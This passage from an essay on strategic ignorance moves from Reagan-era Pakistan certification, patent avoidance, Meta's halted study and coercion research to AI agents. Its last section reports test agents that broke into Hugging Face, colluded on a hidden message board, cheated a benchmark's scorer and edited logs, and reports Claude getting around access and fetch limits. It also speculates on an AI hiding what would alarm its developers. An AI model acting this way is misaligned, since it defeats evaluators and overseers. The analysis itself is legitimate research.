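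US intelligence had been following Pakistan's nuclear program for years. In July 1982, an American envoy secretly confronted Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, with what the envoy called "incontrovertible intelligence", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. That November, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

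Reagan certified Pakistan in October 1986. The following week, the newspaper article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence reports that Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress toward a weapon.

The records for 1987 show the conflict most fully. In July, American agents arrested Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel for Pakistan's nuclear program. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the argument that followed.

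- In August, Michael Armacost of the State Department told Zia that American information showed Pakistan enriching uranium to above 90 percent, which is suitable for bombs. Zia had promised Reagan to stay below 5 percent. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word.
- In November, Shultz recommended that Reagan certify Pakistan again. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US arms control agency, asked Reagan to delay in order to keep pressure on Pakistan.
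- On December 17, a jury convicted Pervez. The same day, Reagan told Congress he had concluded that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.
- On December 29, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that Pakistan's purchasing network could not exist without "government approval, protection, and funding".
- In January 1988, Reagan formally invoked a second law, which cut off aid to countries that illegally bought American nuclear materials, and then used a national security exception to keep the aid flowing.

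These records don't prove that Reagan's statement was false. A country can have bomb-grade uranium, and even all the parts of a bomb, without having assembled one, and the law covered only possession of a device. This narrow wording let the administration give the answer it wanted even though it knew almost everything that had led Congress to ask.

The certification also hid little from Congress. Representative Stephen Solarz, who had written the second law, had told Zia in Pakistan in May 1986 that the country's plant was making bomb-grade uranium. The State Department prepared a classified briefing for Congress on the Pervez case. The certification mattered because the Pressler Amendment made military aid depend on a president's written statement, not on what the intelligence agencies believed. Representative James Leach complained that the second law put the administration in such a difficult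 position that a waiver was almost inevitable.

Kornhauser points out that a group may be unable to act on something every member knows, because each member may also need to know that the others know. In Washington, many people knew about Pakistan's program, and knew that others knew, but the law had no effect until one official said so. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and the aid had become less important to Washington, President Bush could no longer certify Pakistan. Pakistan then did not receive 28 fighter jets it had ordered, as Senator Pressler (1995) told the Senate.

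The Reagan administration was better off knowing about Pakistan's nuclear program and keeping quiet than it would have been not knowing. Intelligence about the program allowed Armacost to challenge Zia and diplomats to ask West Germany to stop a sale of aluminum tubes. If American agencies had stopped looking, the administration could have certified with a clearer conscience that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon, but it couldn't have done either of these things. An organization that can keep a fact out of its official statements therefore has little reason to avoid learning it.

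### Engineers who do not read patents

Companies sometimes do choose real ignorance, and patents are the best-known example. A patent publicly describes an invention and gives its owner the right to stop others from using it without permission. Ignorance is no defense against a patent claim, but it can reduce the damages a company owes. US law lets courts award up to three times ordinary damages, and they have reserved the increase mainly for deliberate infringement. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2003 that some companies avoided reading competitors' patents for fear of triple damages.

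The Supreme Court strengthened this motive in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016). Under the previous test, a company could usually avoid higher damages if its lawyers came up with a reasonable defense at trial, even if nobody had thought of it when the company copied the invention. The Court rejected this test and told judges to consider what the infringer knew when it acted. Justice Breyer stressed in a separate opinion that knowing about a patent is not enough to justify higher damages, but a company that has never seen the patent is still safer.

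An example with invented figures shows how reading a patent could leave a company worse off. The company suspects that a rival's patent may cover its new product. There is a 10 percent chance that the wording clearly covers the product, in which case the company would owe $10 million. Otherwise the wording is vague, and there is a 20 percent chance that a court will make the company pay the same amount. If the company reads the patent, it can redesign the product for $4 million and owe nothing.

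| | If the wording is clear (0.1) | If the wording is vague (0.9) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not read the patent | $10 million | $2 million | $2.8 million |
| It reads the patent, and damages stay the same | $4 million (redesign) | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| It reads the patent, and damages triple | $4 million (redesign) | $4 million (redesign) | $4 million |

Reading the patent has a decision value of $0.6 million, because the company can redesign when the patent clearly covers its product. The strategic effect is −$1.8 million, because the threat of triple damages makes the company redesign even when it would probably have won in court. Overall, the company is $1.2 million better off not reading the patent. It would want to read it if it expected knowing about the patent to raise damages by less than a third.

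When engineers follow a rule from managers or lawyers not to read patents, the whole company may remain ignorant of what the patents contain. The engineers also lose whatever they could have learned from them, although the patent system is meant partly to teach others about inventions. The rule covers only patents, so they can still read scientific papers, study the market and take rival products apart.

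### Research that Meta stopped

A company can also stop producing knowledge about itself. In court filings made public in November 2025, US school districts and others suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and other social media companies described a study called Project Mercury, which Meta's researchers had begun in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

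According to the plaintiffs, Meta then ended the project and did not publish the findings. The company said internally that negative publicity about Facebook had biased the results, but the filings quote a researcher who believed the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

Meta replied that it had stopped the research because the study's method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had chosen misleading quotations. It also said it had spent more than a decade listening to parents, studying the issues that mattered most and making changes to protect teenagers.

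The filings accuse Meta of keeping the first results from the public and of ending the project. Withholding the results would be silence, since people at Meta had seen them. Ending the project would be a choice not to know, because it would keep everyone, including Meta, from learning what further work might have found. Meta's explanation could justify both decisions, since a badly biased study is a poor guide for the company and the public. But a company that distrusted only the method, and did not fear the answer, would still have reason to run a better study.

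Lawyers can influence both choices. In October 2025, a judge in a separate case brought by the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not keep certain legal communications confidential. The judge relied on evidence that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about teenagers to limit its liability. Meta said that these legal discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

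If knowing about harm makes a company liable, its lawyers have a reason to discourage research into it. But a company that doesn't know which features hurt people can't fix them, and its customers, regulators and former employees may find out about the harm anyway.

### When avoiding knowledge counts as having it

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can reduce the reward for ignorance by treating some people who avoid a fact as if they knew it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to patents in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied most of it. It chose a fryer sold outside the United States, which carried no American patent markings. It hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and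 told Pentalpha that its fryer was clear.

SEB accused Pentalpha of encouraging others to infringe, a claim that required proof that Pentalpha knew about the infringement. The Court held that willful blindness was enough if two conditions were met.

1. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

Carelessness does not meet these conditions, and neither does ignoring a risk that seems small.

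In the patent example, suppose a court might also triple the damages of a company that had avoided reading the patent. If the chance of this is above about 21 percent, not reading costs more than $4 million on average, so the company does better to read. The doctrine can therefore remove the advantage of not reading without catching every evasion.

The first condition uses a difficulty raised earlier, that choosing what not to know takes knowledge. Pentalpha could hide the copying from its lawyer only because it understood why the copying mattered. Someone who avoids one damaging fact usually suspects what it is, and the law punishes that suspicion.

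A company that avoids reading any patents is harder to hold liable than one that avoids a particular patent, because it can say that it had no particular patent in mind. Judges have disagreed about whether this defense works. In 2019, a federal court in Texas let a case against the phone maker HTC go forward on the allegation that it had a policy of not reviewing other people's patents. Other courts have said that such a general policy doesn't show that a company suspected anything. If they are right, the law leaves companies a reason to avoid reading patents altogether rather than avoid only particular ones.

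Splitting knowledge among employees may not protect a company either. Kornhauser imagines a sales manager who gives fraudulent figures to a finance chief, who puts them in a report that the chief executive repeats in public. The manager knows the figures are false but the chief executive makes the false statement, so the facts needed to establish responsibility are split between them. In 1987, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Many courts have been reluctant to extend this reasoning to a company's intentions.

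### How far the comparison with an AI holds

The cases differ in whether anyone in the organization had the information.

| Case | What someone avoided | Who arranged it | Who was kept from it | Did anyone in the organization know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots to kill Castro | Telling superiors plainly | CIA officials | The public, some senior officials and perhaps presidents | Yes |
| Diversion to the contras | Asking the president | Poindexter | Congress, the public and, by Poindexter's account, Reagan | Yes |
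| Pakistan's certification | An official finding that would end aid | Reagan, on Shultz's advice | Hardly anyone | Yes |
| Unread patents | Reading what rivals had patented | Managers and lawyers | Engineers | Often not |
| Meta's study, as the plaintiffs describe it | Publishing results and seeking more | Meta | The public | Yes for the first results, no for later ones |

In the three government cases, the organization collected the information, and the arrangement affected only who heard it or would admit knowing it. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a capable AI system would limit what it learns. A system that divides its knowledge among copies could behave like the CIA, collecting information but limiting which copies receive it.

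The company cases come closer to real restraint, but the companies' motive may not apply to an AI system. Deniability mostly protects people who can lose money, office or liberty, and an AI system has no money of its own and can't go to prison. It might still have a reason not to look too closely at the consequences of its work if its developers would retrain it or shut it down for knowingly doing harm but forgive the same harm done in ignorance. Its developers could weaken that reason by judging the system by what it should have found out, as the Church Committee did with presidents.

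Euphemism would probably protect an AI system less than it protected American officials. Developers can often record every document a system opens and every message it sends, so they have better evidence of what it knew than Church's investigators had of what Eisenhower knew. This makes it easier to tell real ignorance from false ignorance, at least while the developers control the records.

The people responsible for an AI system have a more familiar motive for not knowing, which is fear of punishment. A company might tell its system not to read patents, or not to study whether a product harms its users, because a court could treat whatever the system found as the company's own knowledge. This restraint would not come from the system's own goals, and it would last only as long as the system obeyed. Courts could also discourage such ignorance, since a company whose system can search millions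 of documents overnight will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

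## Does a dominant agent have less to gain from ignorance?

Much strategic ignorance is useful only because others can hurt the agent or refuse it something it needs. A dominant agent, one far stronger than every other agent it deals with, can often prevent the damage, tolerate it, or deter it with the threat of heavy retaliation. A capable AI system that became dominant might therefore lose many of its reasons for avoiding information.

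### When closing a channel is worthwhile

Suppose an agent can keep a communication channel open or visibly close it. The information it carries is worth 6 units of utility to the agent. The channel may also carry threats, and giving in to one loses the agent 10 units. Closing the channel stops the threats because, as Schelling saw, nobody gains by threatening someone who can't hear.

An agent that expects a threat with probability 0.8 loses 8 on average to threats if it listens. Closing the channel gives up only 6, so the agent does better to close it. A dominant agent can ignore most threats. If it expects one worth obeying with probability only 0.1, closing the channel avoids an average loss of 1 but still gives up 6, so it does better to listen. The two choices are equally good when the probability is 0.6.

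A dominant agent may still gain from ignorance, because a weak party may be able to do great damage. Suppose the only threat the agent faces comes from someone who has a 0.05 probability of being able to do damage of 200. The agent would give up anything less than 200 rather than suffer the damage, so the threatener can demand almost that much.

| | Average loss to threats if the channel is open | Value of the information | Gain from closing the channel |
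|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, threatened often (0.8 × 10) | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Dominant agent, threatened rarely (0.1 × 10) | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Dominant agent, facing a weak but dangerous party (0.05 × 200) | Almost 10 | 6 | Almost +4 |

The last result is easily reversed. If the dangerous party asks for only 10, the agent loses just 0.5 on average by listening, and it should keep the channel open. Closing the channel is also a mistake if there is more than a 40 percent chance that the dangerous party will do the damage anyway.

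The value of the information may also change with the agent's power. A better weather forecast is worth more to someone who owns a thousand farms than to someone who owns one. If the information were worth 60 to the dominant agent, none of these threats would justify doing without it.

### Military threats between states

Historical cases provide some evidence of how often strong parties face threats worth obeying. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another materially change the existing situation and threatened to use force otherwise. He excluded threats made during wars, threats against rebels and terrorist groups, and demands that a state accept the loss of something the other side had already seized. He included bluffs because a target can't always recognize one at the time. He counted a threat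 as successful if the target complied with the main substance of the demands.

| Which state spent more on its military? | Threats | Successful threats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state making the threat | 163 | 59 | 36.2% |
| The target | 47 | 28 | 59.6% |
| All cases | 210 | 87 | 41.4% |

The better-funded side received fewer than a quarter of the threats, as we would expect if the argument about dominance is right. Some threats came from several states at once, so the 210 cases contain 242 pairs of threatener and target. A minor power threatened a major one in only 16 of those pairs, or about once every five years.

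But states with bigger military budgets gave in to most of the threats they did receive. These cases make up 28 of the 87 successful threats, nearly a third. In 1922 and 1923, for example, Turkey demanded that British, French and Italian forces leave territory it claimed from Greece.

These success rates don't show that being weak makes a threat more effective, because states choose when to make threats. A weak state has good reason to keep quiet unless it has some special advantage, such as caring much more about the disputed territory, so the few threats it makes are likely to be promising ones. A strong state can risk threats that are less likely to work. It may also get much of what it wants without asking, because its neighbors know what it would do if they refused, and those successes wouldn't appear in the data. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like this one can't replace an analysis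 that accounts for other factors.

The data also can't show how often a government protected itself by not hearing a threat, because Sechser included only cases with a clear demand. Deliberate ignorance would rarely have been possible in those cases anyway, because a government could hardly have convinced anyone that it hadn't noticed the threat. In 162 of the cases, the threatening state mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers, and newspapers or other public sources reported more than 90 percent of the cases at the time.

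### Why strong states' threats fail

Strong states mostly threaten weaker ones, yet their threats usually fail. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that they fail because the weaker state fears further demands.

Suppose a strong state demands a border district worth 10 to a small neighbor, and the neighbor would lose 25 in a war. If the neighbor thought this was the last demand, it would hand over the district. If it expects two more demands of the same size, it would lose 30 by giving in to all three. It does better to fight now, provided that fighting will persuade the strong state to leave it alone afterward.

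The strong state could avoid the war by asking for less or by offering compensation worth more than 5. Sechser argues that militarily stronger states are more likely to offer too little, because they tend to underestimate how much their targets fear future demands. His example is Finland, which refused Soviet territorial demands in 1939 and then fought a far stronger army.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro offer a simpler explanation in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. A threat works only if the target believes both that refusing will bring punishment and that complying will prevent it. Power makes a coercer's threat to punish more believable, but it also makes its promise of restraint less believable. A target may therefore refuse because it expects more demands whatever it does, without hoping to deter anything. In the 1990s, the senior Iraqi official Tariq Aziz complained that Iraq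 had no guarantee against another attack whether or not it met the United Nations inspectors' demands.

To test this idea, Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. When the scenario described China as more powerful, people found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. They trusted the assurances more if China had shown restraint in the past.

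Even nuclear weapons don't reliably produce obedience. In Sechser's data, states with nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 threats (18 percent) against states without them, compared with 45.8 percent in all other cases. A later book by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counts a threat as successful only if the target complied before the threatening state used force. By that standard, nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017). The samples are small, and three of the nuclear states' ten successes were a single event, counted once for each country that made the threat.

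Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are hard to believe because a nuclear attack is a poor way to seize territory or change another government's policy, and the attacker would face a harsh reaction from the rest of the world. An agent that can destroy its opponents may therefore still be unable to make them do what it wants.

### Refugees as leverage

Weaker parties have often coerced stronger ones without threatening military force. In *Weapons of Mass Migration*, Greenhill studies coercive engineered migration, in which someone deliberately creates or manipulates cross-border migration to win concessions from another state. She finds at least 56 attempts between 1951 and 2006, and another eight cases where the evidence is inconclusive. The target was generally the more powerful side, most often the United States, followed by Western European democracies.

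In 1972, for example, Uganda's ruler Idi Amin announced that he would expel most of the country's Asians. About 50,000 of them held British passports, and Britain was reducing its military aid to Uganda. Amin set a deadline of 90 days, which Greenhill interprets as giving Britain a chance to change its mind about the aid.

A coercer can threaten to send more people than the target country can cope with. It can also exploit divisions inside that country. Democracies have promised to protect people fleeing persecution, but some of their citizens don't want to bear the burden. A government then faces trouble at home whether it admits the refugees or turns them away. A large army doesn't help much with that problem, and giving the coercer what it wants may look like the easiest way out.

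In an interview with Greenhill, E-International Relations (2023) summarized her book as finding that the coercers achieved nearly all their goals in 57 percent of cases and at least some in nearly 75 percent. *Migration as a Political Tool* (Tran, 2026) defines partial success as the target meeting some of the demands by changing a policy, reversing an action or offering concessions. Sechser counted only full compliance, so the 57 percent is the fairer comparison with his 41.4 percent.

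Even that comparison is rough, because the two researchers selected their cases differently.

| | Sechser | Greenhill |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1918–2001 | 1951–2006 |
| Who makes the threat | States only | States and other groups |
| What they threaten | Military force | A movement of people across borders |
| Which cases count | Explicit demands for a material change, outside wartime | Attempts to win concessions, sometimes hidden inside a migration with other causes |

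Greenhill begins in 1951 because that year's United Nations Refugee Convention wrote down the obligations that coercers exploit. She often has to judge whether a government was using refugees as leverage or had other reasons for driving them out. Attempts that quietly failed may be harder to spot than those that won a concession, which would make the tactic look more successful than it was. A second edition of her book is to add dozens of cases, many of them older ones she hadn't known about. She told E-International Relations that the success rate may be high because coercers use the tactic very selectively, against targets they consider highly vulnerable. *Coercive engineered migrations and environmental stress* (2025) similarly finds that it works more often against domestically unstable states.

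Sechser counts the American threat that returned Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, to power in the 1990s as a victory for the stronger side. Greenhill treats it as a victory for the weaker one, arguing that the exiled Aristide had used the flow of Haitian refugees to push a reluctant American government into intervening. A researcher who looked only at the military threat would miss Aristide's earlier pressure.

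These cases show that a dominant party can face threats worth obeying, but not that ignorance would protect it. Refugees arrive whether or not the government has listened to the coercer who sent them, and the coercer can state its demands in public. Greenhill advises likely targets to watch conditions in other countries more carefully and to pay closer attention when someone starts to sound threatening, so that diplomats can act before a crisis begins.

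Greenhill also describes a way to resist threats that requires no ignorance. A government that is ready to take in everyone who comes can defy the coercer. This is much easier if the public accepts the refugees, so she suggests preparing people in advance and compensating the communities that would bear most of the burden.

Tran quotes her more recent view that many governments are now less embarrassed about breaking their promises to refugees, and that coercers have turned to other kinds of pressure. A target's weak points depend on what it cares about. If an AI system wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi and had plenty of spare computers, a blackmailer would have little to threaten. An AI that cared about people's welfare could be vulnerable to anyone able to hurt people, even someone much weaker than the AI.

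### An AI without rivals

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a superintelligent agent that faces no significant rivals or opposition and can decide global policy alone. He thinks an agent would value better thinking especially highly if its goals were fairly unbounded, so that it could always use more resources, and if it were in a position to become the first superintelligence. Success could then let it shape the whole future. The social exceptions on his list would mostly not apply to an agent with no others to worry about.

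A singleton could still have reasons to hold back, and Bostrom suggests some that apply to technology. The singleton may have committed earlier to not developing a technology, and may still be bound by that commitment after it has stopped being useful. It may also doubt its own stability. A world government, for example, might avoid inventions that would help rebels, or that would make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce if the government fell apart.

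Similar reasons could apply to knowledge. A dominant AI made up of many copies might prefer that none of them discover an easy way for one copy to seize control from the rest. That preference would rule out a few dangerous inquiries, but very little of science or history.

Doubt about whether rivals exist could bring back more of the strategic reasons for ignorance. Bostrom writes that if a superintelligence can't be sure that no other powerful superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for seeking resources and similar things "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". In the channel example, even a slight doubt might matter, because a rival of similar strength could threaten far greater losses than a weak party could. If the rival could extract 10,000 units, a 1 in 1,000 chance of hearing from it would mean an average loss of 10 units, again more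 than the channel's information is worth.

The information to avoid in that case is about what other powerful agents have committed to, as in a commitment race. Avoiding it helps only if those agents can tell that the AI has done so. A civilization in a distant galaxy couldn't see whether the AI was listening, though it might try to predict this. The AI also can't learn whether it has rivals without looking for them. It could look for physical signs of other civilizations, such as enormous structures around stars, and put off investigating what their builders might demand.

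Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might suspect it was living in a simulation run by another superintelligence. The simulator could see everything the AI learned and could switch it off, so the AI wouldn't really be dominant. Bostrom says the right response would depend on the AI's guesses about which kinds of simulation are most likely. Some simulators might punish curiosity and others might reward it, so without evidence about which kind is more common, the AI has no clear reason to learn less.

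An AI system would also probably not be dominant at first. While its developers could still retrain it or shut it down, it might have good reason not to learn things that would alarm them. If it expected to become dominant, it could learn those things later, so its ignorance would only delay the search. Developers who understood this would be less reassured by its choice not to know.

### Watching the weak and reassuring them

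Dominance can make information about weaker parties more valuable, because the dominant agent has more to lose and more parties to worry about. Suppose 100 weak parties each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming able to do damage of 200, and each would demand almost that much. The agent's average loss is then about 10, the same as with the single dangerous party. If watching them through the channel lets the agent stop three-quarters of the threats before anyone can make them, the loss falls to 2.5. Closing the channel would then avoid a loss of only 2.5 and give up information worth 6. The agent is better off watching if it can stop more than 40 percent of the threats.

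Bostrom notes in passing that human beings might be a threat to a superintelligence. Such an agent would have reason to learn which people could interfere with it, what tools they had and what they were planning. People would most want to keep these same facts from it.

But watching can frighten the people it is meant to control. Cebul and colleagues' argument implies that a strong party has more trouble than a weak one convincing others that it won't exploit them. Suppose a small country will trade with a powerful neighbor only if the neighbor doesn't know where its defenses are. If the trade is worth 8 to the neighbor and a map of the defenses is worth 6, the neighbor gains by visibly doing without the map. The neighbor's strength gives it this reason to stay ignorant, since a country too weak to attack could have the map without scaring anyone.

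A dominant AI might find this kind of reassurance hard to give. If it could map the defenses in an afternoon, few people would believe that it hadn't done so or never would. It might have to let the other side control the cameras, or rely on a record of restraint. Cebul and colleagues recommend such a record to powerful states, and it doesn't require ignorance. The AI would also have much less reason to care whether anyone trusted it if it could take what it needed by force, at little risk to itself.

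The weaker side often has more to gain from not hearing from the stronger side. In Sechser's data, the target was a minor power in 85 percent of the threatener-target pairs, so minor powers more closely resembled the agent in the first row of the channel table. If people ever had to deal with a dominant AI, they might be the ones with reason to close channels, for instance by keeping it from privately contacting the officials or engineers whose help it needed.

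This would work only as long as the AI needed them. After Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies drove its army out. Sechser records such outcomes separately from successful threats, because the stronger side got what it wanted without the target's consent. Refusing to hear a threat gives no protection against an opponent that can take what it wants without consent.

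## What do today's AI agents do when they could look or not look?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most seem to have hoped to learn how the test was scored. Some of these agents also avoided seeing the answers to their own tasks because they believed the scorer would disqualify them for seeing them.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

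The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

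ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited with the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. Although they already had the answers, they still needed to know how the scorer worked, and they hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would tell them.

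METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
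| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. METR adds that some of the second group may have wanted the records to learn about the scorer.

The labels are not very reliable. The model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR's investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it reviewed.

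Other evidence supports this. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to search for legitimate solutions. Some also risked their own results to learn about the scorer. They arranged for details about it to reach the message board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. The details would arrive too late to help them, and a malfunction could make them fail.

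None of this shows a general tendency to seek knowledge. Bostrom's convergence thesis concerns agents with very different final goals, but these agents were all trying to pass the same test, and knowing the scoring rule would help each of them do so. About 95 percent of them also ran on the same model.

Agents showed some signs of searching more widely. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned that other agents' logs might contain new ideas even if all their attempts had failed. When looking takes little effort, an agent may look at many things that are unlikely to be useful. Most of this exploration, though, served the agents' shared effort to cheat on the test.

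### Agents that refused to see the answer

The agents called any agent that had seen its own flag illegitimately "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. When an agent that hadn't seen its flag asked about a new way to deceive the scorer, another advised it to practice on something harmless first, because a failed attempt could expose it to the flag.

This is strategic ignorance in a working AI system. The flag was useful in itself, and the agents avoided it only because they expected the scorer to treat them worse for having seen it. They also believed the scorer could tell, since the transcript would record them looking. They avoided only this one string of characters, while searching through other people's private data.

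Poisoned agents tried to undo what they had learned. Some edited the logs they could reach, though they suspected that the scorer used a different copy. One considered forcing a reset of its software environment, which would have removed recent activity from its transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state. METR found no evidence that, by July 13, any agent had altered the real record of its past actions.

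They were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag, and avoiding it gave the agents no protection.

An example with invented figures shows why learning about the scorer still helped these agents a lot. Suppose an agent that doesn't look at its flag has a 20 percent chance of passing some other way, while an agent that looks will pass only if the scorer doesn't read transcripts. If the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the scorer doesn't read them, it should not look. If it can first find out whether the scorer reads transcripts, it can look only when the scorer doesn't, and its chance of passing rises from 20 to 28 percent. Like the small company bidding to provide internet service, these agents had a reason to seek one fact because they had a reason to avoid another.

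### Claude and blocked information

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups them into four categories, two of which concern getting information. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world effects. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

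In these cases, a barrier meant to keep information from Claude did not stop it from looking. But we can't tell how often this happens from a list of unintended actions. The list also leaves out any occasion when a model chose not to find something out, because nobody would have reported that as an incident.

An earlier report suggests that Claude, too, was searching in order to complete a particular task. Anthropic reviewed a set of cybersecurity incidents and concluded that its models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except in some cases when they tried to end the task.

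### Giving models a choice about evidence

Experiments can directly offer a model the choice of whether to look. In the best-known human experiment of this kind, in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied what they called moral wiggle room. They used versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money she and another person receive.

In a simple version, the chooser can take $6 or $5 for herself. Taking $6 may leave the other person with much less than taking $5 would, or it may be better for both of them. The chooser can find out which for free before she decides. People who know that taking $6 will hurt the other person often take $5. When they can avoid finding out, more of them take $6, because their uncertainty gives them an excuse to act selfishly and still appear fair, to themselves as well as to others.

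*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether AI models avoid evidence for a similar reason. Each model had to decide whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It could inspect evidence about the system's safety first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and canceling earned nothing. Each of the four models went through the benchmark's 900 scenarios five times.

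When the scenario offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96.3 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.3 percent, GPT-5.5 68.4 percent and o3 48.3 percent. The models looked much more often when the possible problem was serious. For example, o3's rate rose from 15 percent for negligible problems to 89 percent for severe ones.

A separate experiment used 50 scenarios to examine why models skipped the evidence. Some versions deducted points for looking. Others included a statement that the model would have to fix any problem it found, which might delay or cancel the launch.

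| How often the model looked | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking is free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking is free, but the model must fix what it finds, with possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Looking costs 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The duty to fix problems did not deter GPT-5.5 or Opus from looking, as it should have if they had been avoiding responsibility. When looking took away 60 points, adding the duty and the possible cancellation even raised the rates at which they looked, to 55 and 96 percent respectively. When looking took away no points, o3 looked much less often under those conditions, but its rate recovered to 86 percent when Tafveez kept the duty and removed the threat of delay or cancellation. Most of o3's avoidance therefore came from the threat to its points.

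This result for o3 is the closest any of the four models came to strategic ignorance, but it depends on the wording. In the main set of scenarios, one version warned that asking for the report would trigger a mandatory review, which might cancel the project. All the models, including o3, looked more often in that version than when looking lost them many points. Tafveez suggests that such language may make an inspection seem like a required procedure.

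The models explained nearly all their choices as calculations of expected value, but their behavior only partly fits that explanation. If a problem would certainly cause a failure, an inspection with no point deduction is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10 percent and 105 points when it is 70 percent. An agent that maximizes points should therefore give up 60 points to look in the second case but not in the first. When Tafveez raised the chance of a problem to 70 percent in scenarios where models had skipped the evidence, o3 changed its decision in 9 percent of them, GPT-5.5 in 19 percent, Sonnet in 30 percent and Opus in 66 percent. Removing the point deduction for looking changed the decision in 91 to 100 percent of the selected cases for every model.

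None of the models' explanations for not looking was labeled as strategic ignorance. This is weak evidence about their motives, because models can leave out what influenced them. The labeling rules also favored the label "expected value" whenever an explanation compared costs and benefits. The changes in behavior are better evidence, and for three of the four models they suggest that the price of looking matters much more than any wish not to know.

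### Habits without strategy

A model can also search too little or too much out of habit. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), models could uncover hidden information before making a choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered very little, while GPT-4o Mini uncovered a lot at a high cost. Six other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched in a way closer to how people did. These models are now old. Nobody else in the task responded to what a model learned, so the differences in how much they searched had no strategic purpose.

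*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) tested repeated choices over 100 rounds. On average, 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices matched those of a player who follows the most recent result, a far higher share than for people. A model with this habit may neglect what it could learn from earlier rounds, but it isn't choosing to stay ignorant.

Some of an AI agent's habits may come from human writing about human behavior. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments on AI agents. Some of the human effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A single sentence giving the agent a personality could weaken, remove or reverse an effect. A model that refused information in the moral wiggle room game might therefore be reproducing a result described in its training data. Such a habit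 could make it avoid information even when ignorance gained it nothing, and a different prompt might make the habit disappear.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

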